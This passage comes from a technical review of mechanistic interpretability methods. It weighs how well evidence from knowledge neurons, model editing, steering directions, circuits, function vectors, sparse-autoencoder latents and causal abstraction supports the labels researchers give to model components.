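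This shows that the method detects neurons that change the probability of a word, whether or not the reason has anything to do with knowledge. It doesn't show that the neurons found for facts are grammar neurons, since a method can find components for both. Niu and colleagues also found that changing the activations of these neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed which word the model ranked first. They conclude that MLP blocks store patterns of word use rather than facts. That is a broad conclusion too, but the label "neuron that promotes 'Dublin' after certain prompts" fits the evidence better than "neuron that knows the capital of Ireland".

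The difference matters because others have relied on the name. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) treats activity in these neurons as a sign that a model is recalling a fact during reasoning. This assumes that the same neurons express a fact in every context, whereas the original experiments used short fill-in-the-blank sentences.

### Where facts are and where edits work

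Some researchers have used successful edits as evidence of where a model stores a fact. ROME, a method from 2022, changes the weights of one MLP block in the middle layers so that the model says, for example, that the capital of Canada is Rome. Its developers chose this location using causal tracing, a form of denoising.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits work best where causal tracing locates a fact, as they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. The tracing results did not indicate which MLP layer was best for replacing a fact, and edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located it. For one variant of the task, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer to edit was a far better predictor.

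Causal tracing and editing may test different things. Tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover an answer. An edit only has to add something to the residual stream that outweighs the old answer, and it can do that before or after the point where the model normally retrieves the fact. A successful edit is therefore evidence that a layer can control the answer, not that the fact was stored there. The study tested causal tracing on whole layers, so it provides little evidence about whether Dai and colleagues had found the right neurons.

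It is also doubtful that these edits change a fact. Niu and colleagues tested whether ROME's edits held when they reversed the statement, so that a model edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada. They also replaced words with synonyms, such as "tooth pain" for "toothache". ROME did poorly on both tests, which suggests that it changes how the model completes particular phrases.

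### Controls for steering

A direction needs controls as much as a head or a neuron does, because pushing activations far enough in any direction changes what a model writes. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared steering directions with three kinds of control in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The comparison covered seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). Each steering direction was the average difference between activations on answers that show the behaviour and on answers that do not.

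The simplest control is a random direction of the same length, which tests whether the size of the intervention explains the result. Raj's second control repeats the original calculation but randomly swaps the two answers in about half of the pairs. These label-shuffled directions come from the same text, so they test whether the result depends on the behaviour or just on the examples. Because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, the third control adjusts the strength of random directions until they disrupt the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does, measured by KL divergence.

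Raj tested 20 control directions of each type in each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The last column gives the share of the 109 cases in which the real direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls' effects.

| Control | Matched on | Average change from control | Real direction clearly better |
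|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length | 0.1 points | 96% |
| Label-shuffled direction | Length and source text | 0.1 points | 73% |
| Disruption-matched direction | Effect on unrelated prompts | 0.3 points | 84% |

The effects of individual control directions vary widely, even though all three controls have little effect on average. Shuffled directions are as likely to push towards a behaviour as away from it, so their effects cancel out in the average even if each is large. In Llama 3.1, the real direction clearly beat its shuffled versions in only 53% of cases. The source text alone can therefore produce directions with a sizeable effect on the behaviour, which a study using only random vectors would not have shown.

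A single random direction can also have a consistent effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model while it wrote stories, using a direction from a probe that predicts whether the next event will change a relationship between characters. At the second-highest strength, adding this direction raised the share of such events by 17.1 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4. A random direction of the same length, orthogonal to the probe's, lowered the share by 6.6 points at that strength and by 7.8 at the highest.

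The size of the steering effect therefore depends on the baseline. Compared with the random direction instead of the unsteered model, adding the social direction had an effect of 23.7 points and subtracting it had one of 17.8. Adding and subtracting the direction both worked with either baseline, so the main finding holds. But Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, which can't show whether the drop it caused is typical of random directions. Using many, as Raj did, gives a range to compare the result with.

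Steering both ways, by adding and subtracting a direction, is a useful control. In a small trial with a Gemma model, subtracting the equivalent direction at a fairly high strength reduced social events by 13.9 points, as expected. But adding it also reduced them, by 11.7 points, and most of the stories became incoherent. A researcher who had only subtracted the direction could have mistaken this damage for evidence that the direction controls social events.

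Beating random directions shows that the choice of direction matters, but the chosen direction may still affect behaviours other than the one it is named for. Raj chose steering strengths that kept losses on three benchmarks within a set limit. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics, which was not one of the three, still fell by an average of 10.2 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. In OLMo, adding the social direction also caused a 9.8-point drop in the share of events that change the physical world.

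A direction can pass a random control mainly because it serves the whole task. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that a Llama model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning, a pattern it calls overthinking. Activations distinguished these errors from others moderately well. Erasing the corresponding direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas erasing ten random directions made almost no difference. That comparison alone doesn't justify the label "overthinking direction", because about 88% of the direction coincided with a general one that separates wrong answers from right ones. Steering with the overthinking direction in 29 different ways also failed to correct the errors.

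## Testing whether a label holds on new prompts, tasks and models

A component can pass every test of specificity and still do its labelled job only on the prompts that researchers happened to use. Generality comes in three kinds, and each allows a broader name:

- **Across wordings:** if the result survives changes of phrasing, format or language, the name can refer to a task and not just to one sentence template.
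- **Across tasks:** if the component does the same thing in other tasks, the name can refer to an operation, such as copying names.
- **Across models:** if a fixed search rule finds similar components in other models, the name can refer to a kind of component that researchers can expect to meet again.

A label can hold across new prompts, tasks or models without holding across all three. For example, a head might copy names in every task GPT-2 small can do but have no counterpart in a newer model.

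### New wordings of the same task

The 26-head circuit that contains the name movers supposedly discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the circuit on sentences where this algorithm should fail. The first version inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names occur twice and neither is left to output. The second also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times. The table gives the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" for the whole model and for the circuit with everything else mean-ablated.

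| Sentence | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still ranks "Mary" above "John", though by a smaller margin, and the circuit does better than the model because of how the ablation works. The published circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but none from the second "Mary", because the original sentences never repeated her name. Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the information that "Mary" is repeated, leaving "John" as the only name detected as a repeat. One S-inhibition head attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the isolated circuit.

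Nainani and colleagues then used the original path-patching method to search for circuits on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for the doubled name and 20 for the tripled one, and these larger circuits recovered 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The name movers again had the largest direct effects on the answer. The label "name mover" therefore holds on these sentences, but the algorithm needs revision. The model did better when "Mary" came first, which may be partly due to a previous-token head that favours whichever name appears first. But the wording changed little, since every sentence still ended with the same kind of clause.

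Heads can also keep their roles while responding to different information. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the name task one prompt at a time in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Whenever a head attended to a token, they looked for the signals that caused it to, meaning a small set whose removal would push the attention weight below a threshold. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one direction of the head's QK matrix. The circuits differed mainly with the order of the names in GPT-2, and with smaller changes of wording in Pythia. Across languages, the models reused components, but the signals were often specific to one language. A label for what a head copies may therefore apply more generally than an explanation of why it attends where it does.

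Whole circuits transfer less reliably. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. For a circuit from variant A tested on variant B, they calculated

shortfall = score of B's own circuit on B − score of A's circuit on B

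and counted the transfer as a failure if the shortfall was larger than the noise in the scores. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. For the name task, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways. By contrast, all 9 pairs for completing repeated sequences did, which fits the strong evidence that induction heads handle such patterns.

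Some of the drops were large. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A failed transfer does not show that any particular head has changed its role, since the circuit may only be missing a few connections. The measure also misses some differences because it only detects shortfalls. The name-mover circuit outperformed the model on new sentences, so it would count as transferring.

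A high score on a mix of wordings can come from several mechanisms under one label, so researchers should also test each wording separately. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition and box questions. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. When they searched on each type of question alone, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit mostly combined parts of these two.

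A direction can work across languages but fail when the answer words change. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They trained a direction in Gemma-3-4B so that patching along it from a prompt with the opposite rule would switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". It did so on all 32 new prompts in one test and on 98 to 99% of 100 new prompts in a larger one. It also worked in 97 to 100% of cases when the rest of the prompt was in Tamil or Chinese. But when the answers were "fox" and "owl", it switched them at most 1.3% of the time, and training on two pairs of words together did not help with "fox" and "owl" either. "Dog–cat direction" is therefore a better label than "router direction", which would imply that the direction links conditions to answers in general.

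### Outputs that carry a task into a new prompt

Researchers can test a label that names an operation by moving the component's output into a different prompt and checking whether the model performs the operation there. Function vectors, which represent the task shown by the examples in a prompt, pass this test. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) selected ten function-vector heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each task, they summed these heads' average outputs into one vector and added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt.

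With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J gave the intended answer in 5.5% of cases, averaged over six tasks such as finding antonyms and naming capitals. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5%, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 it raised the figure from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only questions the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J's figure to only 9.5%, so the selected heads' outputs are much more effective than a general summary of the prompt.

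The vectors also worked in unfamiliar settings. Across 20 other prompt templates without useful examples, they raised GPT-J's average from 6.2% to 40.0%. After text like 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions with the right antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. The effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers rather than simply supplying the answer. These heads therefore have the fairly general role of passing on which task the model should do. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also derives function vectors for GPT-J, with a method that needs no shuffled-example prompts, so the finding does not rest on one way of choosing heads.

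The antonym vector does not represent only the concept of an antonym, because function vectors also depend on the prompt's format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested seven concepts in four Llama and Qwen models, presenting each concept through open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

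The team then looked for heads whose outputs do stay similar across formats. For each head, they measured the similarity of its outputs on every pair of prompts and calculated

concept score = rank correlation between the similarity of two outputs and whether the two prompts share a concept

The heads with the highest concept scores were almost entirely different from those with the largest effects on the answer. In each of the four models, the top-ten lists for the two measures shared at most one head, and the top-twenty lists shared at most four. The team adds up the outputs of the high-scoring heads and calls the sum a concept vector.

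In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended with the word "salty". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when the team added an antonym vector to Llama 3.1 70B.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54) |
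| English, multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Concept vectors gave more consistent results, but they had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept. They may strengthen a task that is already active in the model but be unable to start one. The team multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 in this model, so the test does not show what either does at its normal size.

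The difference between the two sets of heads could have arisen because the team measured effects by patching between prompts of the same format. They therefore repeated the patching between formats, and again found function-vector heads and no concept heads among the five most influential. This result is less conclusive for multiple-choice targets, where even the most influential head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 or 0.02. Still, a head that causes a model to produce antonyms may not represent "antonym" in a general way, and one that represents it consistently may have little effect on the output. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as examples, and Opiełka and colleagues cite it as evidence that instructions and examples give different task representations.

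### Heads that fail to carry a computation

Many published labels rest on ablation, decodability and patching within a single kind of prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether heads that pass such tests also carry the computation they seem to perform. The tests form a ladder with four steps:

1. **Necessity:** ablating the head harms one family of prompts more than others.
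2. **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read the requested computation from the head's output.
3. **Ablation reversal:** after the head has been ablated, restoring its normal output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model favour the answer to the original computation.

Passing one step does not guarantee passing the next. The heads came from versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

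The clock-time heads in Qwen looked promising. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other family. The most important of them was head 0.0, in the first layer. To measure ablation reversal, Quirke calculated

repair = (damage from ablation − damage left after restoring the output) / damage from ablation

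Restoring the head's output on the question's tokens gave a repair of 0.82, while restoring it only where the model produces the answer gave 0.06. The head therefore matters while the model processes the question. At this point, a researcher could easily have called it a "time-addition head".

For the transfer test, suppose one prompt asks for the time 2 hours after 5:00 (7:00) and another asks for the time 2 hours before 5:00 (3:00). If the head's output on the first prompt contains the instruction to add, copying it into the second should make 7:00 more likely. In the experiment, copying outputs from addition prompts into matching subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely.

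The control used pairs of prompts that asked for the same computation but differed in other ways. Copying the head's output between them raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.338, making that answer about 3.8 times as likely. There was no new operation to transfer, so the increase must have come from something else in the source prompt. If the head carried addition specifically, changing the operation should have produced a larger effect than the control, but the effect was smaller by 0.129. Irrelevant answers in the same format also became more likely, which suggests that the patch moved general information about the source prompt. This is plausible for a head in the first layer, which can only combine information about the tokens because no earlier layer has processed them.

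The control therefore defeats the label "time-addition head", but not the finding that the head is necessary for time questions. Without it, the rise of 1.209 would have looked like a successful transfer. Other heads failed more plainly, because moving their outputs hardly changed the answer or changed it in the wrong direction:

| Model and prompts | Head | Repair on the question | Change in log-probability of the source answer |
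|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digit properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four steps. But the full transfer test, with its controls, covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt family. Each family had 25 questions with fixed templates, and the results for heads lack complete confidence intervals.

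The test might also miss a portable computation if a head carried one. As a positive control, Quirke added a known function vector to Qwen on prompts that left the comparison unspecified, and success rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, which is closer to what the head tests require. A second control used tiny transformers trained on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact representation of the operation, and adding a direction for the other operation changed the answer in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two runs formed no such representation, so they provided no test of the method.

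These controls show that the method can detect some transferable computations, but neither tests an attention head that must override an explicit instruction in a large model. Transfer between heads can succeed in at least some settings. In GPT-2 small, patching in the outputs of S-inhibition heads from a different sentence reversed the model's choice of name. A head might also take part in addition without carrying an instruction to add that works elsewhere. Failure at the fourth step is therefore good evidence against naming a head after a portable computation, but weaker evidence that the head has no role in that computation.

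### Name movers in a newer model

A label that holds throughout one model may still describe only that model. Induction heads have good evidence of generality across models, because researchers can find them with the same random-token test everywhere. The evidence for name movers is weaker. Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for them in Gemma-3-4B by patching heads between sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. For each head, they measured

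share of swing = (logit difference after patching − original logit difference) / (logit difference in the other sentence − original logit difference)

The strongest head accounted for only 0.27 of the swing. Three of the ten strongest heads had a copy score of zero, whereas all three name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%. Many heads in Gemma-3-4B therefore seem to share the work of choosing and copying a name, and some heads that affect the answer do not copy names.

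The team did not measure GPT-2's heads in the same way, so the comparison is inexact, and they describe it as suggestive. Some heads in Gemma-3-4B may well be name movers. But a researcher cannot assume that a few name movers are mainly responsible for the behavior in a new model just because they are in GPT-2 small.

### Reproducing steering with open autoencoders

Even a small change of setting is a hard test for a latent's label, because every new autoencoder produces a new set of latents with new labels. Researchers can still test whether the method gives reliable labels elsewhere. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that latents in Claude 3 Sonnet had understandable labels and could steer the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce this in Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about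 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers.

The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation also rose steadily from unrelated sentences to ones clearly about coffee. Strengthening it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing it removed coffee from a description of a Swedish breakfast. Latents for sadness and for hypothetical phrases like "would have" also worked as labelled.

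Other labels described the trigger too broadly or too narrowly. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The activation and steering evidence both supported a label about a string of letters rather than coffee. A latent with a label about hazards or influential experiences was active on any use of "exposure", including in photography, and one with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

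Latents with the same label could also behave differently. Three latents in different layers were labelled "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects when the team steered with them. Within layer 18, five latents had labels about coffee, and the team wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label. The latents usually responded more strongly to words or phrases written for another label than to their own, so the finer distinctions in the labels were unreliable.

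The effect of steering depended heavily on strength. With a tennis latent at a strength of 1, the model's stated favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at 2. A latent about coffee and health led the model to mention coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6, and at 8 the grammar began to break down. Reporting only the best strength would have hidden these differences.

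Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and used a single random seed for steering, so their results do not show how often labels fail. They also could not tell whether a failure came from the latent, its automated label or the steering method. The autoencoders they used were much smaller than the largest one used for Claude, which had about 34 million latents, and a better autoencoder might avoid some of these problems. Their successful examples show that the method can work in another model, but each label needs its own tests.

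## Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Even when a label holds on new prompts, other labels may fit the same evidence. Suppose patching a direction makes a model act as though two names in a sentence had swapped places. The model may normally use this direction to store the order of the names. Or the patch may have changed the answer in a way that never occurs in an ordinary run.

### Waking an unused pathway

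Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a false success can happen. For a patch along a direction to have the expected effect, activations along the direction must differ between the two prompts, and changes along it must affect the output. A direction can get these two properties from different sources if it lies halfway between

- a disconnected direction, along which the prompts differ but which has no effect on later components, and
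- a dormant direction, along which ordinary prompts do not differ but which would change the output if they did.

For a two-dimensional example, let the first number in an activation be its position along the disconnected direction and the second its position along the dormant one. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along the diagonal combines two parts:

1. The part of A along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5).
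2. The part of B at right angles to the diagonal is (−0.5, 0.5).
3. Their sum, the patched activation, is (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, which neither prompt produces, so the output changes. Patching along either axis alone would not have changed the output, because the first number has no effect on it and the second is 0 for both prompts.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which pass on the position of the names, and the name movers, but it contributes little to the task. The team looked for a direction that carries the position using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They measured

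decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before)

which is 0% if the patch has no effect and above 100% if the model then prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | Decrease | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
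| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, yet replacing it along one direction removed almost half of that preference. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which cannot affect the output by itself, eliminated most of this effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, so it is a better candidate for the label "name-position direction".

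The same problem could explain why editing a fact can succeed in layers where causal tracing does not locate it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit ROME makes, so an edit could also work through a dormant pathway.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a direction the model uses will usually have a disconnected part.

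To show this, they return to a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries the signal, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5 along either the third unit or the diagonal between the first two. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the faithful direction. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, the patch gave an output of only 1.8, or 20% of the full change from 1 to 5.

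We get 20% only if we leave the remaining vector shorter than length one. The same calculation gives 40% for the supposedly illusory diagonal. If we rescale both vectors to length one, as the patching formula requires, both keep their full effect. With or without rescaling, the test fails to single out the faithful direction in this network, which supports the broader point. Makelov and colleagues also accept that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

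Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so three with effects this size could together change the answer. The teams disagree about what a successful patch reveals about a model, but neither believes that the MLP block normally carries much information about name position. The label "name-position direction" is therefore unjustified for the MLP direction on either view.

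*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes patching the whole activation as a control. If we split an activation into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP activation would have to contribute about −55 percentage points.

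DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. When Qwen2.5-0.5B classified film reviews, patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation. The model may still use a direction that shows an excess, since even the residual-stream direction in the table has a larger effect than the whole stream. But a larger effect is not, by itself, stronger evidence for a label.

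### Counting every explanation of a small network

Nobody can check every possible explanation of a language model's behaviour, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The team looked for circuits that compute XOR by themselves, then for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit.

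They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for places in the network that match their steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The other checks whether only the first is on or only the second is on. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who tried only one algorithm would have got a perfect score with no sign that the other also fit.

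The number of rival explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, though only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

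These totals count circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection, so they probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations. But the two XOR algorithms are real rivals because their intermediate steps differ. It is unclear how common such rivals are in language models, which have far more room for them but also have to perform many more tasks with the same weights.

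### Circuits that change with the data and settings

In a language model, researchers can at least repeat the search for a circuit and see whether the result changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using EAP-IG and similar fast approximations. It calculated overlap as Li and Subramani did, but for connections instead of components.

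One study tested sensitivity to the data by drawing 100 new datasets from the original one, repeating some examples and omitting others. The resulting circuits had a mean overlap of 0.561. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated data and 0.799 with rephrased prompts. The general pattern therefore seems more stable than the exact list of connections.

Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to choose a later year than the one in the prompt. Two combinations of settings gave circuits with 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the circuits were about equally good by the usual standard, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. Two circuits for the name task overlapped even less, at 0.071, but that result is less informative because both disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts.

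Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, a connection's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average. With the fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. They therefore warn that unstable circuits do not prove that several explanations are correct, since some of the variation may be noise. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

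Membership in a discovered circuit is weak evidence for a component's label unless the component remains in the circuit when either the data or the discovery method changes.

### Causal abstraction and what it assumes

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. In the name task, for example, one of the algorithm's intermediate variables might record whether the person who gives the drink came first or second in the opening clause. Researchers set this variable to the value it has for another sentence and make what should be the corresponding change inside the network. If the algorithm and the network then give the same answers across many pairs of sentences, the algorithm counts as a description of the network. The share of matching answers is called interchange intervention accuracy.

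To make the change in the network, researchers need to know which part of an activation stands for the variable. They use an alignment map, which converts the activation into new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable, then convert the result back. In DAS, the map is a rotation, so each coordinate corresponds to a direction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that

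- the possible inputs can in principle be listed one by one, as texts can;
- every layer preserves all the information about the input;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output; and
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The result is possible because a sufficiently flexible map can do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. If an activation still identifies the whole input, the map can compute the variable's value by itself and output a new activation that leads to the required answer.

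In experiments with a non-linear map, an algorithm for the name task perfectly matched Pythia models that had random weights and did not solve the task. But when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Testing on unseen names can therefore expose some false matches, although the proof does not show which maps will generalise.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this general result. In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the model's ability. But a linear search could miss a variable that the model represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no non-linear causal variable was then known in a pretrained large language model, though researchers had found one in small recurrent networks. Linear maps are therefore a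 reasonable starting point, but the assumption of linearity needs checking for each variable.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* (2026) that if one direction distinguishes two kinds of input and another controls the output, a linear map can connect them even if the model never does. For example, a subject's gender does not determine whether an English verb is singular or plural. Yet the researchers trained a map for Pythia-1B that made "are" more likely than "is" after "man" when they patched in information from a sentence about a woman.

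The same thing can happen with a plausible algorithm. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A published benchmark had suggested that Llama-3.1-8B might have a variable for this. Rotations failed to find one, but a slightly more flexible linear map picked out two dimensions, and patching them could change the answer from 91 to 81. When Sutter and colleagues removed these dimensions, accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% after removing random pairs. So the dimensions are sufficient to control the answer but barely necessary for addition. Other components might have compensated for the loss, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence against the label "carry variable".

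The geometry of the activations can also help distinguish a real variable from a false one. In a real case of subject-verb agreement, ordinary activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding verbs. For the false carry variable, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. The team also proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions, so using DAS in its usual form does not rule out this error.

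### Stating the assumptions

All these tests depend on assumptions that a high score cannot confirm, such as that a patch did not work through an otherwise unused pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers should state these identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support a particular causal claim. They must hold even when the method is one that can support that type of claim according to the causal scale.

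In an audit of ten hand-picked interpretability papers, a single coder found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some such assumptions. Lin and Liu also report a larger audit in which none of 30 papers had such a section, but its two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so it cannot establish what the full papers contain.

The larger audit also counted papers that used a score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions. Resolving disagreements between coders strictly gave a count of 19 out of 30, and resolving them permissively gave 26. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit is therefore better evidence that clear disclosure is rare than of the exact number of papers with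 this problem.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper should

1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how sensitive the conclusions are to it, or say what finding would count against it; and
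5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu argue that the original paper on the name-mover circuit should state its assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The completeness tests by Wang and colleagues already bear on the first assumption. Work by Makelov and colleagues bears on the second, but less directly than Lin and Liu suggest, because Wang and colleagues patched whole heads, not directions found by training.

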